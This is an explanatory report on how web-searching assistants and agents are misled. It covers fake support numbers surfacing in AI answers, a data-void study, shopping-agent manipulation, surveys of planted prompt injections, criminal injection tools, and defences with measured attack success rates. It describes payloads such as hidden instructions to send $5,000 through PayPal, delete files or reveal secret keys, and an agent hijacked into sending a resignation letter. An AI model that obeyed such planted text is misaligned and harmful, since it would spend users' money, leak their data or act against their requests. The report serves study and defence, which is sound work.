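A scammer who wants people to call the wrong phone number can publish it on the web as an airline's customer service line, and an assistant that searches the web may present it as the answer. The text that took over Grok had to get past a filter and then get the model to act on it. This scam requires neither step, because the page contains no instructions and the assistant is doing what the user asked.

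### How an AI search answer is built

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up supplement, Ulvexa, to explain the problem. Suppose a parent reads about Ulvexa on a forum and asks an assistant whether it is safe for a child. The model learned nothing about Ulvexa in training, so it writes search queries and gets back a list of pages. It selects material from some of them, perhaps after searching again, and writes a summary with a few links.

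If hundreds of reliable pages cover a topic, a false page affects the answer only if it ranks high enough for the model to retrieve it and the model then uses it over the accurate ones. But if the seller wrote every page that mentions Ulvexa, the model has no other source to use. Researchers call this lack of reliable pages a "data void", a term that Golebiewski and boyd first applied to ordinary search engines.

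People can often tell from ordinary search results that a topic is thinly covered, because the list is an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums. A fluent AI summary hides most of these clues.

### Fake customer service numbers

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin tried to arrange a shuttle to his cruise ship in Venice. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's phone number in the company's app, so he searched Google and called a number highlighted in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google gives to some searches. The man who answered knew the shuttle's price and pickup points and explained the fees persuasively. Rivlin agreed to pay $768.

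The next day Rivlin found two bogus charges on his credit card. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed, so he doesn't seem to have lost any money. The newspaper's columnist then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. This supports Rivlin's account, which otherwise depends on his memory of what Google showed him.

The simplest way for scammers to plant a phone number is to post it on review sites and message boards as a company's support line, and to repeat the claim until it looks well established. The security company CYJAX found more than 154 web pages posing as support pages for 14 airlines, all on a free hosting service. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which scammers break into the websites of universities,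 charities, museums and government bodies and add PDF files that Google can find but the sites' administrators are unlikely to notice.

Three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, have detected active campaigns impersonating 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the scammers put emojis and unusual characters in phone numbers to get past filters, though AI systems can still read them. Deleting a page may not help, because archived copies remain available. The brand count doesn't measure how often assistants repeat the scammers' phone numbers or how many callers pay.

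The security company Aurascape found that Perplexity's assistant presented a scam call centre's number as an airline's official hotline and gave the same number to someone who asked how to book with British Airways. Google's AI Overviews gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, along with step-by-step booking instructions.

It is often hard to tell whether an AI answer caused a particular loss. Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, writes that Marcia Hannon was trying to change Swiss International Air Lines flights for a group of six travellers in their seventies and eighties. She called "the number Google displayed" and signed a credit card authorisation. A company she had never heard of then tried to charge her $4,500, but American Express caught the charge before it went through. The number could equally have come from an AI answer or an ordinary search result.

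Hannon searched Google only after she found that the number on her tickets was disconnected and that 47 people were ahead of her in the airline's online chat. Rivlin had also tried Royal Caribbean's app first, although the company says it shows its number there. Companies that make it hard to reach a person probably make this scam easier, because their customers look for a number elsewhere.

#### How Google and OpenAI responded

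Google told The Washington Post AI Overviews usually direct people to official contact information for common searches. It said it had acted on several of the examples the columnist found and was working on improvements for "rarer queries". OpenAI said many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answers seemed to be gone, but its information could take time to update after a site removes pages.

Both companies rejected reports from Lasker's team. Google classed misleading AI answers as "out of scope" for its programme that rewards people who find security flaws. OpenAI closed its report as "not reproducible", since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This is a weak reason to dismiss a scam, because a fake number that appears in one answer in twenty can still reach many people if enough of them ask.

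However, Google's refusal applies only to its reward programme. The company treats the problem as spam, and in 2026 it extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search. The trade publication PPC Land cautions that Google has tended to introduce spam rules before it had systems to enforce them at scale.

### The same scam in ordinary search

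Fake support numbers were a problem long before AI answers. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes criminals who create phony support sites and buy advertisements to put them at the top of Google results. One man transferred $34,000 in Bitcoin after he called a fake Amazon support number and was told that his account was full of fraudulent charges and that he could be accused of money laundering. AARP's director of fraud victim support calls such scams "an everyday occurrence".

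AI answers draw on much of the same web content as search engines, so they are exposed to the same fake pages but also benefit from the filtering that search companies already do. Google's *Read our new report on how we use AI to fight scams* reports that the company keeps hundreds of millions of harmful and scammy results out of Search every day. But Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst who helped The Washington Post check Rivlin's number, said it was "like shooting sitting ducks" to manipulate the new answer engines with 30-year-old techniques.

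None of these accounts measures whether people are more likely to reach a scammer through an AI answer than through a list of links. There is reason to expect so, because a list may show the company's real website next to the fake one, while an AI answer may give a single number and describe it as official. But an ordinary search can put a fraudulent advertisement above all the other results, so a list of links isn't a particularly safe alternative.

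### Fifty-six invented claims

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, tested how easily false claims on a web page get into AI answers. They invented 56 harmless claims, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about each. They then published one web page per claim, using made-up names and phrases that would be easy to recognise in an answer.

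The researchers put 20 pages on an established website more than six years old and 36 on new sites hosted by GitHub. They submitted 21 of the GitHub pages to Google for indexing and left the other 15 for search engines to discover. Then they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim three times, in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

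The planted page affected 31 percent of the answers. In nearly all of these, the assistant used the page's content and linked to it. In a few cases it used the content without a link, or listed the link without using the content. The results depended heavily on where the page was:

| Assistant | Established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
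| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

The pages in the last two columns were on the same kind of new site. The main difference was that the researchers had submitted one group to Google by hand, which a scammer can also do. The zeros therefore probably don't mean that the assistants recognised an untrustworthy site.

Google indexed the submitted pages and those on the established site within 48 hours. Crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect web pages, reached the established site ten days after launch. The researchers then began asking their questions, repeated them daily until the answers were fairly stable, and recorded the results on day 25. A single false page can get into AI answers in less than a month, and quite possibly much sooner.

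#### How much the 31 percent means

The researchers counted an attack as successful even if the assistant warned the user about the source. Of the 149 answers that used the planted content, 40 included a warning or expressed some doubt. The other 109, about 22 percent of all 504 answers, repeated the content without either. That 22 percent is a better estimate of how often a user would have been misled.

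Some of those answers were also fairly reasonable. One page defined an invented term, "algorithmic sanctuary zones", as spaces where sensors and tracking are switched off. If someone asks what the term means, the only page that defines it is a natural source. The assistant's mistake is not saying that it found only one page, on a site with no particular authority.

The questions also mentioned the false claim or the invented term, because the researchers assumed that someone had already encouraged the user to look it up. The results therefore apply to a parent who asks about Ulvexa by name, but not to one who asks which supplements are safe for children. Scammers who plant fake support numbers don't need to encourage a search, because people already search for airlines by name. But an airline's real number is usually online, so the fake one faces more competition than the researchers' pages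 did.

Competition from other coverage seems to matter. One of the 56 pages tied an absurd claim about an acrylic nails company to the heavily covered Epstein files, and it affected only one answer in nine. This is only one page, but the result fits the data void explanation. Overall, claims attached to recent events had the highest odds of success and conspiracy theories had the lowest, perhaps because loaded questions make the models more cautious.

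#### What users and website owners can change

Sceptical questions didn't help much. The planted page affected 28 percent of answers to sceptical questions and 34 percent of answers to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Sceptical questions did lead to more warnings, which appeared in 41 percent of the affected answers, compared with 16 percent for neutral questions. Including more phrases from the planted page in the question raised the attack's success rate from 31 to 39 percent, so a scammer could benefit from telling people exactly what to search for.

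The researchers also studied "generative engine optimisation", which means writing pages so that AI systems will cite them. In a separate analysis of ChatGPT's searches, pages that used technical terms accurately or had statistics near the top each had more than twice the odds of retrieval. In the main test, however, adding statistics, citations and similar features made no detectable difference. Only ten pages lacked these features, so the test could have missed a modest effect, but it rules out a doubling of the odds.

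### Shopping assistants

Some sellers try to influence AI recommendations by hiding instructions in their pages or using "Summarize with AI" buttons to add content to an assistant's memory. Sellers can also change recommendations through ordinary product information. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes ABxLab, an experiment that varied the prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages shown to several shopping agents. The agents' choices shifted substantially and in predictable directions.

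These shifts were not necessarily all mistakes, because a shopping agent should consider price and ratings. But sellers can fake some of these signals. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures a signal's value by attaching it to one product and varying the price until the agent no longer favours either option. The price difference at that point shows how much extra the user might pay because of a badge or a slogan. The measure is imperfect because changing a price can also change what a model infers about competing products, as other research has found.

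Fake signals can be images as well as text. In one test in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a GPT-5 agent had to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi. The researchers added false bestseller badges to the photograph of the pack the agent normally chose least often. They left the description, ratings and page layout unchanged, so a filter that checks only text would not detect the badges.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* also cites a study in which specially written pages made real search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. Each seller had a reason to do this whatever the others did, but as more sellers did it, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often. So honest sellers can also lose customers, even if no shopper buys a bad product.

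TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports a warning from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, that fake shopping sites are appearing in ChatGPT's answers. A person who follows such a link can still look at the shop before paying, but would lose that chance if an agent completed the purchase. Rivlin became suspicious partly because he didn't recognise the company name on his card charge, and an agent might miss or fail to report such a detail.

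### Why prompt injection filters miss it, and what might work

A prompt injection filter has nothing to detect on a fake support page, because the phone number there looks like any other. Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead security researcher, points out that "it is not the model hallucinating a random phone number". The answer matches its sources, so checking it against them won't help either, and the assistant has to judge whether the sources are right.

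One approach is to give more weight to reputable sites. This should stop many of the pages that CYJAX found on free hosting, but it could backfire when scammers have broken into a university's website, because the PDF they put there benefits from the university's reputation. The results from New York University Abu Dhabi show a similar weakness, since Gemini repeated false claims far more often when they came from an established site.

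Another defense is to require agreement between sources. An assistant that refused to rely on a single page would have rejected all 56 invented claims, though it would also reject much true information about obscure subjects. The sources would have to be independent, because scammers can fake agreement by posting the same phone number on dozens of sites. That repetition can also reveal a scam. The number Rivlin called was listed as the support line for several competing cruise companies, and an assistant could check for such conflicts before showing a number to anyone.

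For phone numbers, verified contact data looks more promising than either. Blumenthal and Lily Ray, a search optimisation specialist, told The Washington Post that Google already has databases of vetted business information and should take numbers only from them. Ray would also prefer Google not to show AI Overviews for these searches. That would remove the authoritative-sounding answer but send people back to links that may contain the same fake numbers.

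A verified database works only if scammers can't add to it. *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) describes scammers who upload AI-generated images containing fake phone numbers to real businesses' listings. An assistant that used only the number the business had confirmed would avoid the fake numbers, but one that also read the images might repeat them.

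## How often planted instructions appear on the real web

A fake support number can fool people directly, but an instruction planted for an AI model does nothing to a human reader, so planting one is worthwhile only if enough AI systems will read the page. The attacks on Gemini, the AI browsers and Grok were mostly researchers' demonstrations, which don't show how often other people plant instructions on the web, or why.

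Two large searches published in 2026 come closest to measuring how often planted instructions appear on the web. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of the web each month.

### Google's search

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search of several of these snapshots, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. Google's researchers first looked for known prompt-injection phrases, such as those that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Gemini then judged whether each passage fitted the document around it, and people reviewed the remaining passages.

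Most of the planted instructions belonged to one of six groups:

- **Pranks**, such as invisible text that asks an assistant to change its tone.
- **Guidance**, in which a site's author asks assistants to add some context to their summaries.
- **Promotion** of one business over others.
- **Deterrence**, which ranged from requests not to crawl the site to a link that leads AI systems to a page of endless text.
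- **Data theft.**
- **Destruction**, such as commands to delete all the files on the user's computer.

Google calls only the last two groups malicious, and it found them crude. Its example of data theft was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, and it thought the file-deleting commands were unlikely to succeed.

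Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google takes as a sign of growing interest. But Google gives no absolute count, so the number could have gone from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also don't contain exactly the same pages, and some sites repeat one instruction on hundreds of pages. If the count is small, a single site could account for much of the increase.

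### One page in about 124,000

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Two reviewers then checked the matches, labelling near-identical ones as a group. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were real instructions to an AI system. Those were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

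The study's headline figures are higher, at 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, which would be about one page in 100,000. The extra pages don't belong in an estimate of how common planted instructions are, because the researchers found them by searching for suspicious phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. Those pages do help to show what planted instructions look like.

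The 9,676 pages belonged to just 285 hosts, and in the combined collection two hosts had 1,463 pages with instructions for an AI to tell a story. In the Common Crawl pages, site operators wrote 81 percent of the instructions. Another 18 percent came from people whose material a platform hosts, such as employers posting job advertisements. Only 220 instructions, or 1.8 percent, were in comments and other user posts. Wang and colleagues tested AI browsers on instructions that a stranger plants in a discussion on somebody else's site, so such instructions seem to be rare on the part of the web that Common Crawl covers.

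Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained a planted instruction in that copy.

The researchers sorted the full collection by purpose. Some instructions count under more than one heading.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
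| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authority |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys or the system prompt |

Most of these instructions seem to come from a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs collect their pages. The owners want to spoil the data or detect the programs, and they probably aren't thinking about people who ask an assistant to summarize a page. Those people can still get random numbers instead of a summary. One job advertisement included an instruction for any AI writing an application to begin by admitting that it was a bot. An applicant could be rejected if the assistant obeyed and the applicant didn't check the letter.

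The 13 attempts at data theft make up less than 0.1% of the total. Some are hard to take seriously, such as one that asked for a copy of the model's prompt data and a limerick about cheese. This fits Google's impression that most people who planted instructions were experimenting or joking.

### How often models obeyed

About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Half of all instructions were in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before the page. Others were in code comments or in the descriptions that sites supply for search engines. Of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 that a visitor would see. Styling such as white text on a white background hid 2,703, and most of the rest were gone when the researchers checked in January 2026.

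To test whether models would follow these instructions, the researchers picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent.

| Form in which the model received the page | Models obeyed | Trial ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
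| Plain text, with the code stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's visible structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models obeyed most often, in 8 percent of the plain-text trials. Plain text probably makes the attack easier because it removes the clues that somebody hid the instruction. An assistant that simplifies a page before reading it may therefore be less safe. The low rates for the two longest forms are partly misleading because many of those pages were too long for some models to process.

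The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 trials and pointed it out in about a quarter of the 800. In six trials across the whole study, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates are far lower than the leak rates that Wang and colleagues measured in AI browsers, but most of the planted instructions here bluntly told the model to drop its task and weren't written to blend into the page. Some of the 100 instructions may also have been missing from the plain-text version, since a header isn't part of the page's text, and the true rate for plain text would then be higher. The trials covered only summaries, so they don't show whether an agent would obey a planted instruction to send an email or make a payment.

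### What both searches miss

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. It also has no private email, calendars or shared documents, so it misses the invitations used to take over Gemini, the phishing emails aimed at assistants, and the promotional links Microsoft counted in email.

A targeted attack could escape detection even on the public web, because a site can recognise an AI agent and show it a different page from the one that Common Crawl receives. Both searches also began with known phrases, so they would miss unusual wording, and Khodayari and colleagues note that theirs would miss other languages and text inside images. The searches might well have missed instructions as natural-looking as those of Wang and colleagues. The rate of one in 124,000 is therefore a minimum, and it mostly reflects the clumsiest attempts.

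### Instructions to send money

Security companies have found more dangerous examples by searching the sites they monitor. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* described pages that tried to make an agent subscribe to a paid plan, donate through the payment service Stripe or buy running shoes. The shoe page included a warning that the agent would fail a test unless it bought immediately. The warning may have been a trick to persuade the model, or the page may have been somebody's experiment.

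The most widely repeated example is an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 appears to have reported it first, having found it on two sites with "pumpkin" in their names. The following month, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint, reported one of the same sites. Some press coverage credited the example to Google, whose post doesn't contain it. This may be because news stories covered the Google and Forcepoint findings together, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* credits Forcepoint.

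Sewani argues that the exact amount, the link and the step-by-step directions show that whoever wrote them was ready to steal money and not just testing. That seems too strong, because adding an amount and a link takes little effort. The theft would also require an agent that reads hidden comments, has access to a PayPal account and can send a large sum without asking the user.

Sewani's ten examples include another donation link and an attempt to obtain secret keys, but also one that asks for a poem about corn and one that inserts the word "cows" into summaries. He takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of their cases, but they found no evidence of coordination. The repetition could also come from people copying one another's jokes.

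A scam that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025 looks more deliberate. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The scammer had hidden the text in many ways, apparently hoping that at least one would get past the checks. If this worked, it could harm even people who never use an AI assistant, because they would see a fraudulent ad that the system should have rejected. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker.

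Unit 42 also measured how common each purpose was in its data. The most common was irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by data destruction (14.2 percent) and attempts to get past content moderation (9.5 percent). Unit 42 gives no total, so these shares can't improve the estimate of how common planted instructions are. Adding the different reports together wouldn't make sense either, because they overlap. For example, Unit 42 found a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times, as did Khodayari and colleagues.

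### Why a low rate can still matter

The figure of one in 124,000 weights all pages equally, regardless of how many people read them. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer instructions on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an assistant that mostly visits well-known sites would probably encounter them even less often.

An attacker can change those odds by making one page easy to find. Suppose 100,000 agents read a page and 0.6 percent follow its instruction, the rate for the two closed models in the summary trials. That page would affect 600 users but barely change how often planted instructions appear on the web as a whole. The rate at which agents follow an instruction to make a payment could be very different, because many agents ask before they buy anything.

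Some scammers are already trying to attract agents in this way. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported malicious sites that impersonated legitimate services and carried instructions for AI agents. One campaign tried to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026). According to SC Media, the researchers traced the campaign to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each tied to a malicious site. The sites asked for small payments, supposedly to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. A user who has allowed an agent to spend small amounts might not notice such a payment.

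A second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its author filled its web page with terms such as "DeBank Login" to make it rank well in search results, and hid an instruction meant to make AI models treat the site as genuine. SC Media describes the impersonation as unsuccessful.

### Tools for sale

Reports in August 2026 that criminals were building tools for prompt injection originated with *Notes from Underground*, which the security company Proofpoint published in July. Proofpoint's researchers found sellers on closed criminal forums offering programs that plant instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

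One sample was an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement with an instruction to send every Excel file to an outside address. VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus products at once, and none of them flagged this one. But Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the part of the file that held the instruction. Another tool hid its instruction in the agenda of a calendar invitation, as Nassi and colleagues had done against Gemini.

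Sellers were also planning to put instructions in online advertisements, for example in the written description attached to an image. This could make a site's popularity a much weaker sign that it is safe, because an advertisement can appear on a respectable page whose owner has never seen the planted text. Common Crawl could easily miss these instructions, since it mostly stores static pages and advertisements often load separately.

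An advertisement for a criminal tool is weak evidence that the tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint called the techniques experimental and had not seen criminals use them regularly or at scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still described the evidence that way in November. Proofpoint suspects most criminals have little reason to switch to these techniques while tricking people directly works so well.

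### Confirmed victims

Google, Khodayari and colleagues, Unit 42, Sewani and Proofpoint report no confirmed case of anyone losing money or data because an assistant obeyed an instruction planted by a criminal. The only claim of losses is in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database. It attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns that Zscaler found, but the summary is labelled as AI-generated and identifies no victim or amount.

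Victims may still exist, because a search of web pages can find a planted instruction but not the people whose assistants followed it. Finding them would take records of what agents read and did, which AI companies may have, or payment disputes in which somebody checked whether an agent had made the purchase. A user who found an unfamiliar $5 charge would probably cancel it, and the bank would have little reason to look for hidden text on a web page.

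## How well defences stop prompt injection

Most planted instructions that researchers have found on public web pages are crude, and recent models ignore nearly all of them. Companies still need defences against attackers who try harder, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can lose its user's money or expose their private data. No company can yet make a language model reliably distinguish instructions from data, so companies combine several imperfect safeguards and hope that another will stop an attack that gets past one.

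### What each safeguard does, and what gets past it

Suppose a woman asks her agent to summarise her unread email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward her tax documents to a stranger. This example is adapted from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

An app may scan a message before the model processes it. Anthropic uses classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and adjusts Claude's behaviour when they find one. A scanner can miss text it can't read, such as the encrypted instructions that Grok followed. It can also miss a malicious request that looks ordinary, such as an email asking for tax documents, which a real accountant might well send to a client.

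Some companies also mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting. Marks help only if the model takes them into account, and attackers can try to forge them, as Nassi and colleagues did in the title of their calendar invitation.

If the hidden text reaches the model, the next defence is adversarial training, in which the company shows the model planted instructions and rewards it for ignoring them. Anthropic does this with simulated web pages. Training makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them, and an attack unlike the training examples may still work.

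If the model does try to forward the documents, other software can block the action. This software checks each action before it happens, so it can work even when the hidden text has completely fooled the model. But it may allow an action that resembles what the user asked for, and it can't prevent harm that involves no action, such as a false summary.

The product may ask the woman to confirm before it sends anything, but this protects her only if she reads the question and it accurately describes what the product will do.

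Limiting the agent's logins depends less on anyone's judgement. An agent that isn't logged in to an account can't send, buy or delete anything there, even if an attacker has fooled it. OpenAI recommended a logged-out mode in its Atlas browser for tasks that didn't need the user's accounts. That mode wouldn't help with the email summary, because the agent needs the inbox, and it wouldn't protect anything the woman had already typed into the conversation.

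### Designs that separate instructions from data

A more ambitious approach builds the separation that language models lack into the software around them. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems. One of them, CaMeL, keeps the agent's plan separate from untrusted data and uses capabilities, the idea Hardy proposed for the confused compiler, to restrict where data may go.

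In the woman's case, such a system would plan from her request alone: fetch the unread messages, summarise them and show her the result. The hidden text arrives after the plan is complete, so it can't add a step that forwards tax documents. If a plan does include sending a file, the software can check whether that file may go to that recipient. The attacker can't override this check, because it follows fixed rules and doesn't interpret the email.

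This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query, but it protects the agent's actions better than its answers. A summary depends on the emails, so a planted sentence can still make it false. The separation also rules out some useful requests. If the woman asks the agent to do whatever her emails require, strangers' text has to influence the plan, so the software can't treat it all as data. A delayed order like the one that opened the window may also get past a fixed plan.

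### OpenAI's automated attacker

A company that wants to train a model against attacks needs a supply of good ones. In December 2025, OpenAI described a language model that it had trained to attack the agent in Atlas. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. Each attack develops as follows:

1. The attacker writes a candidate instruction.
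2. A simulator runs the victim agent and shows how it would respond to that instruction.
3. The attacker receives a full record of the victim's reasoning and actions, and uses it to revise the instruction.
4. After several rounds, the attacker commits to a final version.

Reinforcement learning suits training an automated attacker because an attack may take many steps and succeed only at the end. Earlier automated attackers mostly produced simple failures, such as getting an agent to write a certain phrase or make one unwanted tool call. OpenAI's attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

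In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, which told it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent sent the letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that had worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model.

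OpenAI's attacker has access to reasoning that the company hides from users, which makes OpenAI more likely to find a given weakness before outsiders do. But OpenAI gave no attack success rate (the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the model does what the attacker wants) from before or after the update, so it's hard to tell how much safer Atlas became. Zenity showed that it could still hijack Atlas eight months later. OpenAI had compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

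### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, which report a model's test results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, includes a test of the model as a browser agent, with 129 scenarios containing attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic kept the scenarios out of the model's training and chose ones in which the agent always sees the attack. Each scenario allows ten attempts.

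Anthropic ran the test with no added protection and again with "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines a scanner for incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The table shows the results for models that reason before they answer.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no added protection | Scenarios with a success, no added protection | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
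|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The 3.7 percent for Opus 5 is a share of attempts. An attacker with ten tries got through in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5 percent. The scanner is always on in Claude Cowork, the product that Anthropic tested, so users who don't use auto mode still have some protection. Their risk is somewhere between the two sets of figures.

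The added protection made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half the scenarios without protection and in none with auto mode. How much protection helps depends on its quality. In an earlier test with Claude Opus 4.5, the safeguards from the first version of Claude for Chrome lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent.

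#### How much zero out of 129 can show

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose an attacker could succeed in a fraction *p* of all scenarios like these. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that all 129 hold is (1 − *p*)^129. To find the highest rate that still fits the result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^129 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

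The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.3 percent of scenarios. If many of the 129 scenarios are similar, their results provide less information and the limit is higher. The ten attempts on each scenario are hardly independent, so counting all 1,290 separately would give a misleadingly low limit of about 0.2 percent.

Either limit applies only to attacks like those tested. The system card doesn't show that the red-teamers refined their attacks against auto mode itself, as a determined attacker would.

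#### What fifteen attempts add

Anthropic also used a test that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving harms such as data theft, deleted files or unwanted payments. The test contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

With no added safeguards, the chance of hijacking Opus 5 was 0.2 percent after one attempt and 2.0 percent after 15. If the attempts were independent, the second figure should be higher:

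1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 percent

Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even a rate of 0.15 percent per attempt would give 2.2 percent. The pattern is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where single attempts succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed about 38 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0 percent. Successes seem to cluster in a few weak spots, while other scenarios hold up however often the attacker tries. That's good for most users, but an attacker who finds a weak spot can probably use it again.

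Repeated tries helped attackers more in a test of coding agents, where an automated attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. Only 0.56 percent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With the scanner on, the success rate fell to 0.18 percent, and attacks succeeded in four scenarios.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a target has set up its system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These points apply less to consumer apps than to companies' private systems, because anyone can open an account with the same app, practise on it, and send the victim only the version that works.

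#### Other companies and newer models

The most resistant model from another company on Gray Swan's test was Meta's Muse Spark, which attackers hijacked 16.5 percent of the time within 15 attempts. OpenAI's other GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol, at 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

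Companies have released newer models since July, including Anthropic's November models, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. July's results are a weak guide to them, because a newer or more capable model isn't always harder to hijack. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, at 20.0 percent against 20.8 percent, and Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 in the browser test.

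Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems to resist the attacks in most existing tests. PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of attacks on office tasks is the only one known to have got an attack past the model. If that's right, Google has made a good deal of progress, but the result also shows that a model can pass every earlier test and still fail the next.

### Attacks that stay close to the user's task

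Many test attacks try to make the model drop its task and do something unrelated. Gong and colleagues suspected that models had learned to reject these attacks but not subtler ones. In October 2026 they published NTBench, which tests "near-target" attacks, where the attacker wants an answer that looks right but contains an error or does some harm.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to write a public workshop announcement from planning notes that give the time as 10 a.m. A crude attack adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to print an unrelated word. A near-target attack tells it to write the announcement but change the time to 11 a.m. A harmful version tells it to include the organiser's private phone number, which the user asked it to leave out.

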